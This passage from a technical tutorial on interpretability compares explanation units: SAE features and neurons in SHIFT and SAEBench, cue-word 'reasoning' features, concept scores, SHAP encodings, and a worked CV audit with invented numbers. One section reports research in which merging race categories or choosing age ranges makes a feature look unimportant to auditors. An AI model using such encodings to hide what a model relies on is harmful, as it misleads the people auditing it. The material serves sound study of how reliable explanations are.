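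| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed by judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

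Removing the features nearly eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. With retraining, it performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no female professors or male nurses.

Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. For the neuron row, they instead used gender labels from the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with these labels, neurons did worse than features chosen by reading. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most important features for this task at 82 out of 100 on average, and that of the most important neurons at 36.

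This is strong evidence that features were the more useful unit in this setup, but three details of the experiment favoured features. Fifty-five neurons may be too few, since removing a grammatical ability in the same paper took hundreds of neurons but only a few features. The researchers set features to zero but neurons to their average. Their neurons also included values from after an MLP's mixing step, which Arora and colleagues consider the wrong ones to use, so the experiment doesn't rule out using neurons from before that step.

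The test was also easier than a search for an unknown shortcut, because the researchers who judged the features had planted gender in the data themselves. Someone who didn't know the shortcut might keep a feature for, say, university towns, because it sounds relevant to professors. SHIFT can also miss a shortcut that the SAE doesn't capture, and these SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

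#### Repeating the test on 200 dictionaries

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, automated the experiment to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Their software trains a separate classifier to predict gender and removes the SAE features that contribute most to it. It then calculates how much of the possible improvement the removal achieved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

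$A$ is the accuracy on the intended task, measured after the removal, before the removal, and for a classifier trained on the intended labels. With the values in the table above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining and 0.44 for the neurons.

The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, where the shortcut is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where it is the sentiment of the review. Because the software needs labels for the shortcut, a good score means that a dictionary isolates a known shortcut in a few features, not that a person would have noticed the shortcut by reading those features.

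When 20 features were removed, most types of SAE scored worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, which would spread gender over more features, so that removing 20 leaves more of it behind. They considered whether 20 features were too small a share of a large dictionary, but most types still scored worse with larger dictionaries when they varied the number removed from 5 to 500.

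The clearest exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. It improved with size and scored best, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately than some of the others. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor reason to choose a dictionary for this task. The advantage did not appear in a smaller language model, Pythia-160M, so it may depend on how well the language model represents professions and gender.

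An analyst using a large dictionary may miss some gender features by stopping after the first few. If the corrected classifier's answers still match people's gender clearly more than half the time, more gender features probably remain.

### Concepts and the shortcuts missing from the list

Marks and colleagues also tried a method based on named concepts. They listed 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to each keyword's. A new classifier then predicted the profession from those 20 similarities alone.

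The keyword-based classifier got 83.3% of professions right, far better than the original classifier, and 67.7% in its worst group. But its answers still matched people's gender 60.1% of the time, even though no keyword mentioned gender. This may be because the model associates "nurse" or "clinic" with women, so gender affects the similarities. An explanation of this classifier would give scores to "patient" and "tenure" and look reasonable, but it would leave out gender because gender was not one of the units.

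Concept scores can also rank the listed concepts badly. The best recent evidence concerns images, not text. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) found pictures that show a concept such as smiling, covered the part that contains it, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They compared the resulting concept ranking with one based on covering regions that people or a separate detection system had marked.

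The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for photographs of faces and between 0.26 and 0.34 for everyday scenes. Two older approaches, one that looks for a concept's direction in the activations and one that fits a simpler model to the predictions, reached at most 0.32 and 0.21. Both the new method and the reference ranking rely on covering parts of pictures, which may have helped the new method. An analyst who looked only at the new method's top few concepts could still miss one that mattered.

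This approach also works only if the concept occupies a particular part of the picture. It can't score lighting, for example, because there is no single part to cover. The same would be true of tone in a text.

### When a "reasoning" feature is a cue word

The opposite mistake is to report a sophisticated behaviour when the unit only detects a word. Several studies have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning, and did so by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. But reasoning text is full of words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore", so this method would also select a feature that only detects "wait".

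Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why an SAE might favour the cue word. Suppose that the SAE already has the right directions, at right angles to each other, and that $h_j$ is how much of direction $j$ the activations contain. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best feature activations are:

$$z_j = \operatorname{sign}(h_j)\,\max\left(|h_j| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

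Any contribution smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the word "wait" contributes 1 in a single direction, its feature has an activation of 0.75. If the reasoning has the same total size but varies so much between texts that it is spread evenly over 100 directions, it contributes only 0.1 in each, and all 100 become zero. The paper proves a more general version, in which the part that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The proof concerns an idealised SAE, so it gives a reason to suspect that real SAEs behave similarly, and the paper tests those separately.

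The tests covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, the researchers selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into web text to see whether the tokens alone would activate it.

Inserting cue words affected 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the numbers. Counting only large effects, the share in the main experiments was 23% to 66%. Cue words therefore explain many of the candidates, but far from all.

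The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had passed. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of text to disprove its guess. The first was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, which counted if it produced an activation above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should not activate the feature, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could try up to ten times.

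None of the 248 features survived testing. Many detected phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given" and stopped responding when the same argument was paraphrased.

The result is a good reason not to call a feature "reasoning" just because it is active on reasoning text. It is weaker evidence that models have no reasoning features. The main experiments include no feature known to track reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether a real one would survive ten rounds of attempts to break it. The comparison with web text may also have favoured features that track the style of maths solutions from the start. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many features.

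Cue detectors are less of a problem in SHIFT. Many of the features behind the biased classifier also responded simply to gendered pronouns or names, and removing them worked because the classifier used those words. Whether responding to cue words counts against a feature depends on what the analyst claims about it. Inserting "she" into a man's biography would test the claim that the classifier uses pronouns, since that claim is about words. But the claim that a feature represents reasoning covers everything that reasoning texts have in common, so the feature must still activate when a text is paraphrased.

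### What a high score can't prove

An analyst who finds a suspicious unit at the top of a ranking may conclude that the model learned a shortcut from its training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this step with pictures of cats and dogs. They trained image classifiers on three versions of the data:

- In the first, a faint watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue.
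- In the second, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal, so it said nothing about the answer.
- In the third, there was no watermark.

The first group of classifiers learned the shortcut. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, their performance fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark stopped being a clue. The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to test pictures with and without the watermark.

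The watermarked area got a high score in all three groups, even for classifiers that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the area's score, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier, highlighted much the same places.

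The high scores may have been right, because watermarks had some effect on the output of the classifiers trained without them, which did slightly worse on watermarked pictures. But a score for that effect doesn't show that a classifier had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, which is what "shortcut" means here.

The experiment used images, and the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, so the numbers may not carry over to text. But a similar problem could arise there if an odd name or a string of capital letters got a high score because it is unlike the rest of the text. One check, based on Clark and colleagues' design, is to run the same explanation on a second model trained without the suspected link between cue and label. If the cue scores just as high there, the score is not evidence of a shortcut. If retraining is too expensive, the analyst can instead swap the cue between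 classes and see whether errors follow it, as with the actors' names.

You also can't tell from a score how the model would respond to more of the same cue. Suppose two classifiers both rate a review 0 without exclamation marks and 1 with three. In the first, each mark adds a third of a point. In the second, the rating rises to 2 after two marks and drops back to 1 at the third. If the analyst treats all the exclamation marks as one unit, that unit scores 1 for both classifiers under leave-one-out, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. But if each trend continues, a fourth mark would raise the first classifier's rating and lower the second's.

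A smaller unit helps here, but only with leave-one-out. If each mark is its own unit, removing one changes the first rating by a third of a point and lowers the second by one point, which distinguishes the classifiers. Shapley values give each mark a third of a point in both cases, because the marks are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1.

### Patterns that no single word contains

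Word scores can hide shortcuts that depend on relations between words or on properties of the whole text. For example, a model judging whether one sentence follows from another may only check whether they use the same words, and so decide that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge". Word scores would highlight "judge", "thanked" and "lawyer", which a careful reader would also use, so the explanation would look sensible even though the method is wrong. An analyst can expose the shortcut by replacing words in one sentence with synonyms, which reduces the overlap but keeps the meaning.

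An explanation can completely miss a model's reliance on length. Suppose a model that grades essays adds 0.01 points per word and ignores what the words say. Deleting any word lowers the grade by 0.01, so no word stands out. Sentence scores are more informative. A 30-word sentence scores 0.3 and a ten-word sentence scores 0.1, so an analyst who divides by length will see that every sentence has the same score per word. But if the software replaces words with filler tokens instead of deleting them, the length doesn't change and every unit scores zero. Gradient methods also give zero, because they keep the number of tokens fixed.

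Word scores can also miss a preference based on position. If a model always prefers the first of two answers, changing individual words in either answer has no effect, so the word scores are zero. Swapping the answers reveals the preference.

The table lists these cases alongside the planted shortcuts. "Shown" means an experiment with trained models supports the entry, at least under the conditions tested. "Expected" means the entry follows from how the scores work.

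| Shortcut | Words | Longer spans | Concepts | Units inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Shown: found, if the method suits the model | Expected: points to the right passage but not the word | Expected: missed unless on the list | Shown: heads that respond to an actor's name |
| Ordered pair | Shown: one or both words found. Expected: order hidden | Expected: found if one span contains both words | Expected: missed unless on the list | Expected: found if a unit responds to the order |
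| Overlap between two texts | Expected: looks like careful reading | Expected: both texts score, overlap hidden | Expected: found by using synonyms in one text | Expected: found if a unit detects repeated words |
| Attribute spread through a text | Expected: effect divided, or close to zero | Expected: effect divided among fewer units | Shown: found by rewriting, if on the list | Shown: gender features in biographies |
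| Length or position | Expected: equal or zero scores | Expected: length shows up in the score per word, if the method deletes text | Expected: found by padding or reordering, if on the list | Expected: found if a unit tracks it |

Because someone has to list concepts in advance, it makes sense to start an open-ended search with word scores over many texts, keeping signs and absolute values separate. If a suitable SAE exists, it also makes sense to read the strongest internal features. The analyst can then turn anything suspicious into a concept and test it by rewriting the text. Length, order and overlap are worth testing directly even if the search finds no sign of them, since padding a text, swapping two answers or substituting synonyms takes only a few runs of the model.

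## Checking whether a finding survives a change of unit

Suppose word scores suggest that a classifier relies on an applicant's gender. Before reporting this, an analyst should find out whether sentences or concepts lead to the same conclusion and, if they don't, which result to believe. This procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the model, the question and the way of removing text. Otherwise, any of these could cause a difference that looks like an effect of the unit.
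2. Score the text with at least two units, such as tokens and sentences. With only one, there is nothing to compare.
3. Convert the results to a common coarser unit. A ranking of 300 tokens and a ranking of 12 sentences have no items in common until the analyst combines the token scores by sentence.
4. Repeat the scoring with the same unit and a new random seed. A difference between units means something only if it exceeds the difference between two runs with the same unit.
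5. Cut the text at random places into segments as long as the chosen spans, and score those too. This separates the effect of the borders from the effect of size.
6. When testing which explanation is more faithful, remove the same amount of text for each. Removing more text usually changes the output more, whatever the text says.
7. Edit the input to test the finding directly. This test doesn't depend on any explanation method, so it can settle a disagreement between explanations.

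### Keeping everything else the same

Keeping the model and the question fixed takes care. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited language models that return a probability for each of several listed answers instead of writing text. An update to the software that ran them changed the formula for its confidence score. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives a confidence of 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. An analyst who explained this score before and after the update would be explaining two different quantities. One model also changed 15.2% of its answers to a multiple-choice question when the same request included a yes/no question.

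The method of removing units should also stay the same. Delaunay deleted words by default instead of replacing them with a mask symbol, which keeps the other words in position but is unfamiliar to models trained without it. Either method is reasonable, but using one for tokens and the other for sentences would spoil the comparison.

The attribution method also has to stay the same when the unit changes, because in the airline-assistant experiments some methods did better with sentences and another did better with words. On one dataset, AttnTrace found 28 percentage points more of the original sources with words than with sentences. Tang and colleagues still used sentences for every method in their main tests, however, partly because words made AttnTrace too slow.

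### Converting scores to a common unit

To compare tokens with sentences, the analyst can add up the token scores in each sentence and check the totals against the scores from removing whole sentences. The two scores for a sentence can differ when words in different sentences interact.

Converting sentence scores to word scores requires an extra assumption about how much each word contributed. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, faced this problem with sequences of measurements, such as the brightness of a star over time. They scored whole segments, but their tests needed a score for every point. If each point simply takes its segment's score $\phi_S$, a segment of $|S|$ points counts $|S|$ times. They therefore divided by the length:

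$$\phi_i = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

This improved the test results in the vast majority of cases. In text, dividing a score of 3 evenly across a 30-word sentence would give each word 0.1. The total would be right, but the even split would hide the importance of a single decisive word, so it is safer to convert from the finer unit to the coarser one.

Concepts have no fixed place in a text, so the analyst can only compare what the scores imply, for example by checking whether the sentences and the concepts both point to gender.

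### Separating a new encoding from a new input

Some of the best evidence on this kind of check comes from tabular data, where a person's age can be an exact number or a range. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age first, with a score of 0.99. The researchers then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. They changed neither the classifier nor SHAP, but age fell to fifth, with a score of 0.37.

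This can happen because SHAP tests a feature by replacing its value with values from other people. An age of 30 may be unusually low in the data, but if the data records only "under 50", most other people have the same value, so replacing it changes the model's output little.

In a larger set of tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a new classifier for each encoding. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and it often fell three to five places when it had ranked first. A classifier trained on coarse ages may really use age less, so these results don't show how much of the change comes from the explanation alone.

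The researchers also tried to hide a feature's importance while using what they describe as a fixed classifier. They used an algorithm to search for the age ranges that made age look least important, and they merged race categories. On a task about public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The scores still added up to the classifier's original decision for at least 98% of people with merged races and 88% with age ranges, so an auditor might not notice. However, the paper's formal description of the attack uses a classifier trained on the altered data, which leaves some doubt about whether the classifier stayed fixed.

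Even a fixed classifier doesn't fully isolate the explanation, as Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proved. Patel trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 1994 US census data, and then replaced people's ages with the midpoint of a range. With three ranges containing equal numbers of people, someone aged 50 became 67. Let $q$ be this replacement, $f$ the classifier, $x$ the person and $B$ the people SHAP compares them with. Then:

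$$\text{SHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side of the equation is the same person under a new encoding, and the right side is the original classifier applied to a different person and comparison group. Because the two sides are equal, a new score for age may mean only that the classifier treats 67 differently from 50. The equation doesn't hold for LIME, which draws its samples from the original ages.

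With text, an analyst can avoid this problem by keeping the same tokenizer and grouping its tokens into words or sentences. Grouping changes only which tokens the method removes together, whereas a new tokenizer would change the model's input.

### Measuring the noise

SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so their scores vary between runs. Patel ran both methods several times on the predictions for 120 people, changing only the random seed, and used the typical change in the score for age as a noise floor. Across six encodings, SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor. LIME's change exceeded its floor in only two of the six. Without the floor, all six of LIME's changes would have looked like effects of the encoding.

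LIME may still have responded to the other four encodings. Patel used the same seed for the old and new encodings but different seeds for the noise floor, so an effect below the floor is small compared with the noise but not necessarily absent. Tokens and sentences can't share random samples, so a comparison between them already includes sampling noise, and the repeat run needs a new seed to include it too.

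A noise floor of zero is not evidence that a finding is robust. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, its leave-one-out scores don't vary between runs, but they can still change when the unit changes.

The rankings mostly survived the new encodings. For the typical person, the top three features stayed the same, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.979. This sounds more reassuring than it is, because the correlation covers 12 features and only age had changed. If $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves and there are $n$ features:

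$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When age moves two places and two other features each move one to make room, the squared rank changes sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and $\rho$ is 1 − 36/1,716 = 0.979. Even a fall from first to fifth, as in the income example, would leave a correlation of 0.93 among 12 features. An analyst should therefore also report the rank of the particular feature, word or sentence that the finding is about.

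Stable predictions aren't enough to show that a finding survives a change of unit either. In Patel's study, at most 5.8% of the classifier's decisions changed. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the encoding, the decision stayed the same while SHAP's score for age changed more than it did in 95% of the repeat runs. Patel studied one feature, one dataset and one classifier, so these numbers don't carry over to text, although the method does.

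### Comparing equal amounts of text

Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of dividing a series of measurements, most of which look for natural breaks. Equal-length segments produced explanations as good as or better than those from most of the other methods, and the number of segments mattered more than how they were chosen. Sentences have clearer borders than a series of measurements, so they may have a real advantage over arbitrary segments. An analyst can check by comparing them with random segments of the same lengths, which serve the same purpose as ICE's random token sets.

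The size of a unit also matters when testing which unit gives more faithful explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, where each pair connects two parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. The top item in an explanation might be one token, a pair of tokens or a pair of spans containing ten tokens in total, so removing the top item from each explanation would favour the spans.

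Sun corrected for this separately for every example. If the top three span pairs contain nine different tokens, the test also removes nine tokens for each of the other explanations. A baseline removes random tokens, as many as the span pairs contain on average across the dataset. There were 12 comparisons, from two models, two datasets and three attribution methods:

- When the test removed the top-ranked text, single tokens did best in seven comparisons and token pairs in the other five.
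- When the test kept only the top-ranked text, span pairs did best in seven and single tokens in three.
- When a second model used the explanations to predict the first model's output, span pairs did best in nine.

Sun suggests that spans contain extra words that make the text more coherent but contribute little to the prediction. These words would help when the test keeps only the spans, but would use up part of the removal allowance when it removes them. The most faithful unit may therefore depend on which test is used. On one dataset, span pairs and token pairs also did not clearly outperform random tokens when the test kept only the top-ranked text.

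The models were BERT and BART, which are small and old by current standards. The span pairs also came from an algorithm that groups token pairs and averages their scores, so the results partly reflect that algorithm.

Removing an equal percentage of the units is a simpler correction, but it works only when the units are of similar size. Delaunay removed between 1% and 50% of the units, and always at least one. That is reasonable for words and subwords, but in a text with 12 sentences, removing "1%" removes a whole sentence, or about 8% of the text.

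### Testing the finding without an explanation

A finding that holds under two units can still be wrong, because both sets of scores may share a weakness of the attribution method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof applies to fairly flexible models, including neural networks, and to any method whose scores add up to the change in the output and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

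These methods can fail, but they may still work in some cases. The paper also argues that once someone has defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. To test a suspected cue, a researcher can change it in many otherwise normal texts and measure how the output changes. Changing an irrelevant detail in the same texts provides a control.

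### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives a CV a 48% chance of an interview and an empty page a 50% chance. The analyst explains this probability with Shapley values, removing text by deleting it. The scores are in percentage points:

| Sentence in the CV | Token scores, added up | Sentence removed whole |
|---|---|---|
| I led the women's robotics society at university. | −9 | −3 |
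| I designed pumps for six years. | 7 | 6 |
| From 2019 to 2021 I was at home with my children. | −4 | −8 |
| I have a master's degree in engineering. | 3 | 2 |
| I speak Spanish. | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to −2, as they should. However, the token scores suggest that the classifier marks down women, while the sentence scores suggest that it marks down career breaks. Ranked by the size of their scores, the two sentences swap first and third place, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.60.

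Noise doesn't explain the difference. Five sentences have only 32 subsets, so the analyst can calculate their scores exactly. The token scores depend on sampling. In a second run, the career break and the degree swap third and fourth place, so the correlation between the two runs is 0.90. The average correlation over 200 CVs is also 0.90 between runs and 0.60 between units.

The analyst then cuts each CV at random into five segments with the same lengths as its sentences. Scores for these segments have an average correlation of 0.85 with token scores summed over the same segments, so removing larger pieces is not the main cause of the disagreement. Removing random segments or tokens leaves broken sentences, while removing whole sentences leaves normal text. The classifier may therefore be reacting to "women's" in fragments that no real CV would contain.

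The deletion test seems to favour the token scores, but it may have the same flaw as they do, because deleting scattered words also leaves broken text. Deleting the 11-word sentence about the career break raises the chance of an interview by 7 points, while deleting the 11 words with the most negative token scores raises it by 10. Deleting 11 random words changes it by 3.

Using concepts as the unit doesn't settle the question at first. The chance rises by 7 points when a language model rewrites the CV to make the applicant a man, and by 8 when it fills the career break. The analyst then reads the rewrites and finds that the man's version also replaces the years at home with a job.

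The analyst therefore edits 200 CVs from women with career breaks and checks every edit by hand:

| Edit | Average change in the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| Gender changed, career break kept | +1 |
| Career break replaced by a job, gender kept | +8 |
| Both changed | +9 |
| University town changed | +1 |

Changing the gender has no more effect than changing the town. The classifier marks down career breaks for men as well as women. If the first two results had been reversed, the analyst would have concluded that the token scores were right.

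The employer may still have a discrimination problem. If women take more career breaks than men, the classifier will turn down more women, and deleting the word "women's" from CVs won't help.

### How readers misread highlighted text

Readers can misunderstand even a correct explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews. A stronger red behind a word meant a higher importance score. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the scores at random to separate the effect of the colour from that of the text.

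Colour had by far the largest influence on people's ratings, but word length mattered too. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have a larger coloured area. People also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to strongly positive or negative words. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would matter. Word length also affected ratings in a German study with a fact-checking task, and in an English study that used Integrated Gradients instead of random scores.

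Schuff and colleagues tested only highlighted words. If the coloured area causes the effect, readers may also overrate a highlighted sentence compared with a highlighted token with the same score. Readers' expectations could also affect an audit, since someone who suspects gender bias may take a highlighted "women's" as confirmation.

Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, but most of the other effects remained. An analyst can therefore give every unit a bar of the same width and state the result of the edited-input test next to the chart.

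### What to report

Anyone checking the finding needs these details:

- Unit: what received a score, and what program or person set the borders.
- Tokenizer: its name and version, with the exact token sequence.
- Aggregation: whether the method removed each span whole or someone combined the scores of its pieces, and by what rule.
- Dictionary: the exact SAE file for learned features, or the list of concepts and the edits used for each.
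- Eligible set: which parts of the text or model could receive a score, and which the analyst left out.
- Noise: the number of repeat runs and how well they agreed, next to the agreement between units.
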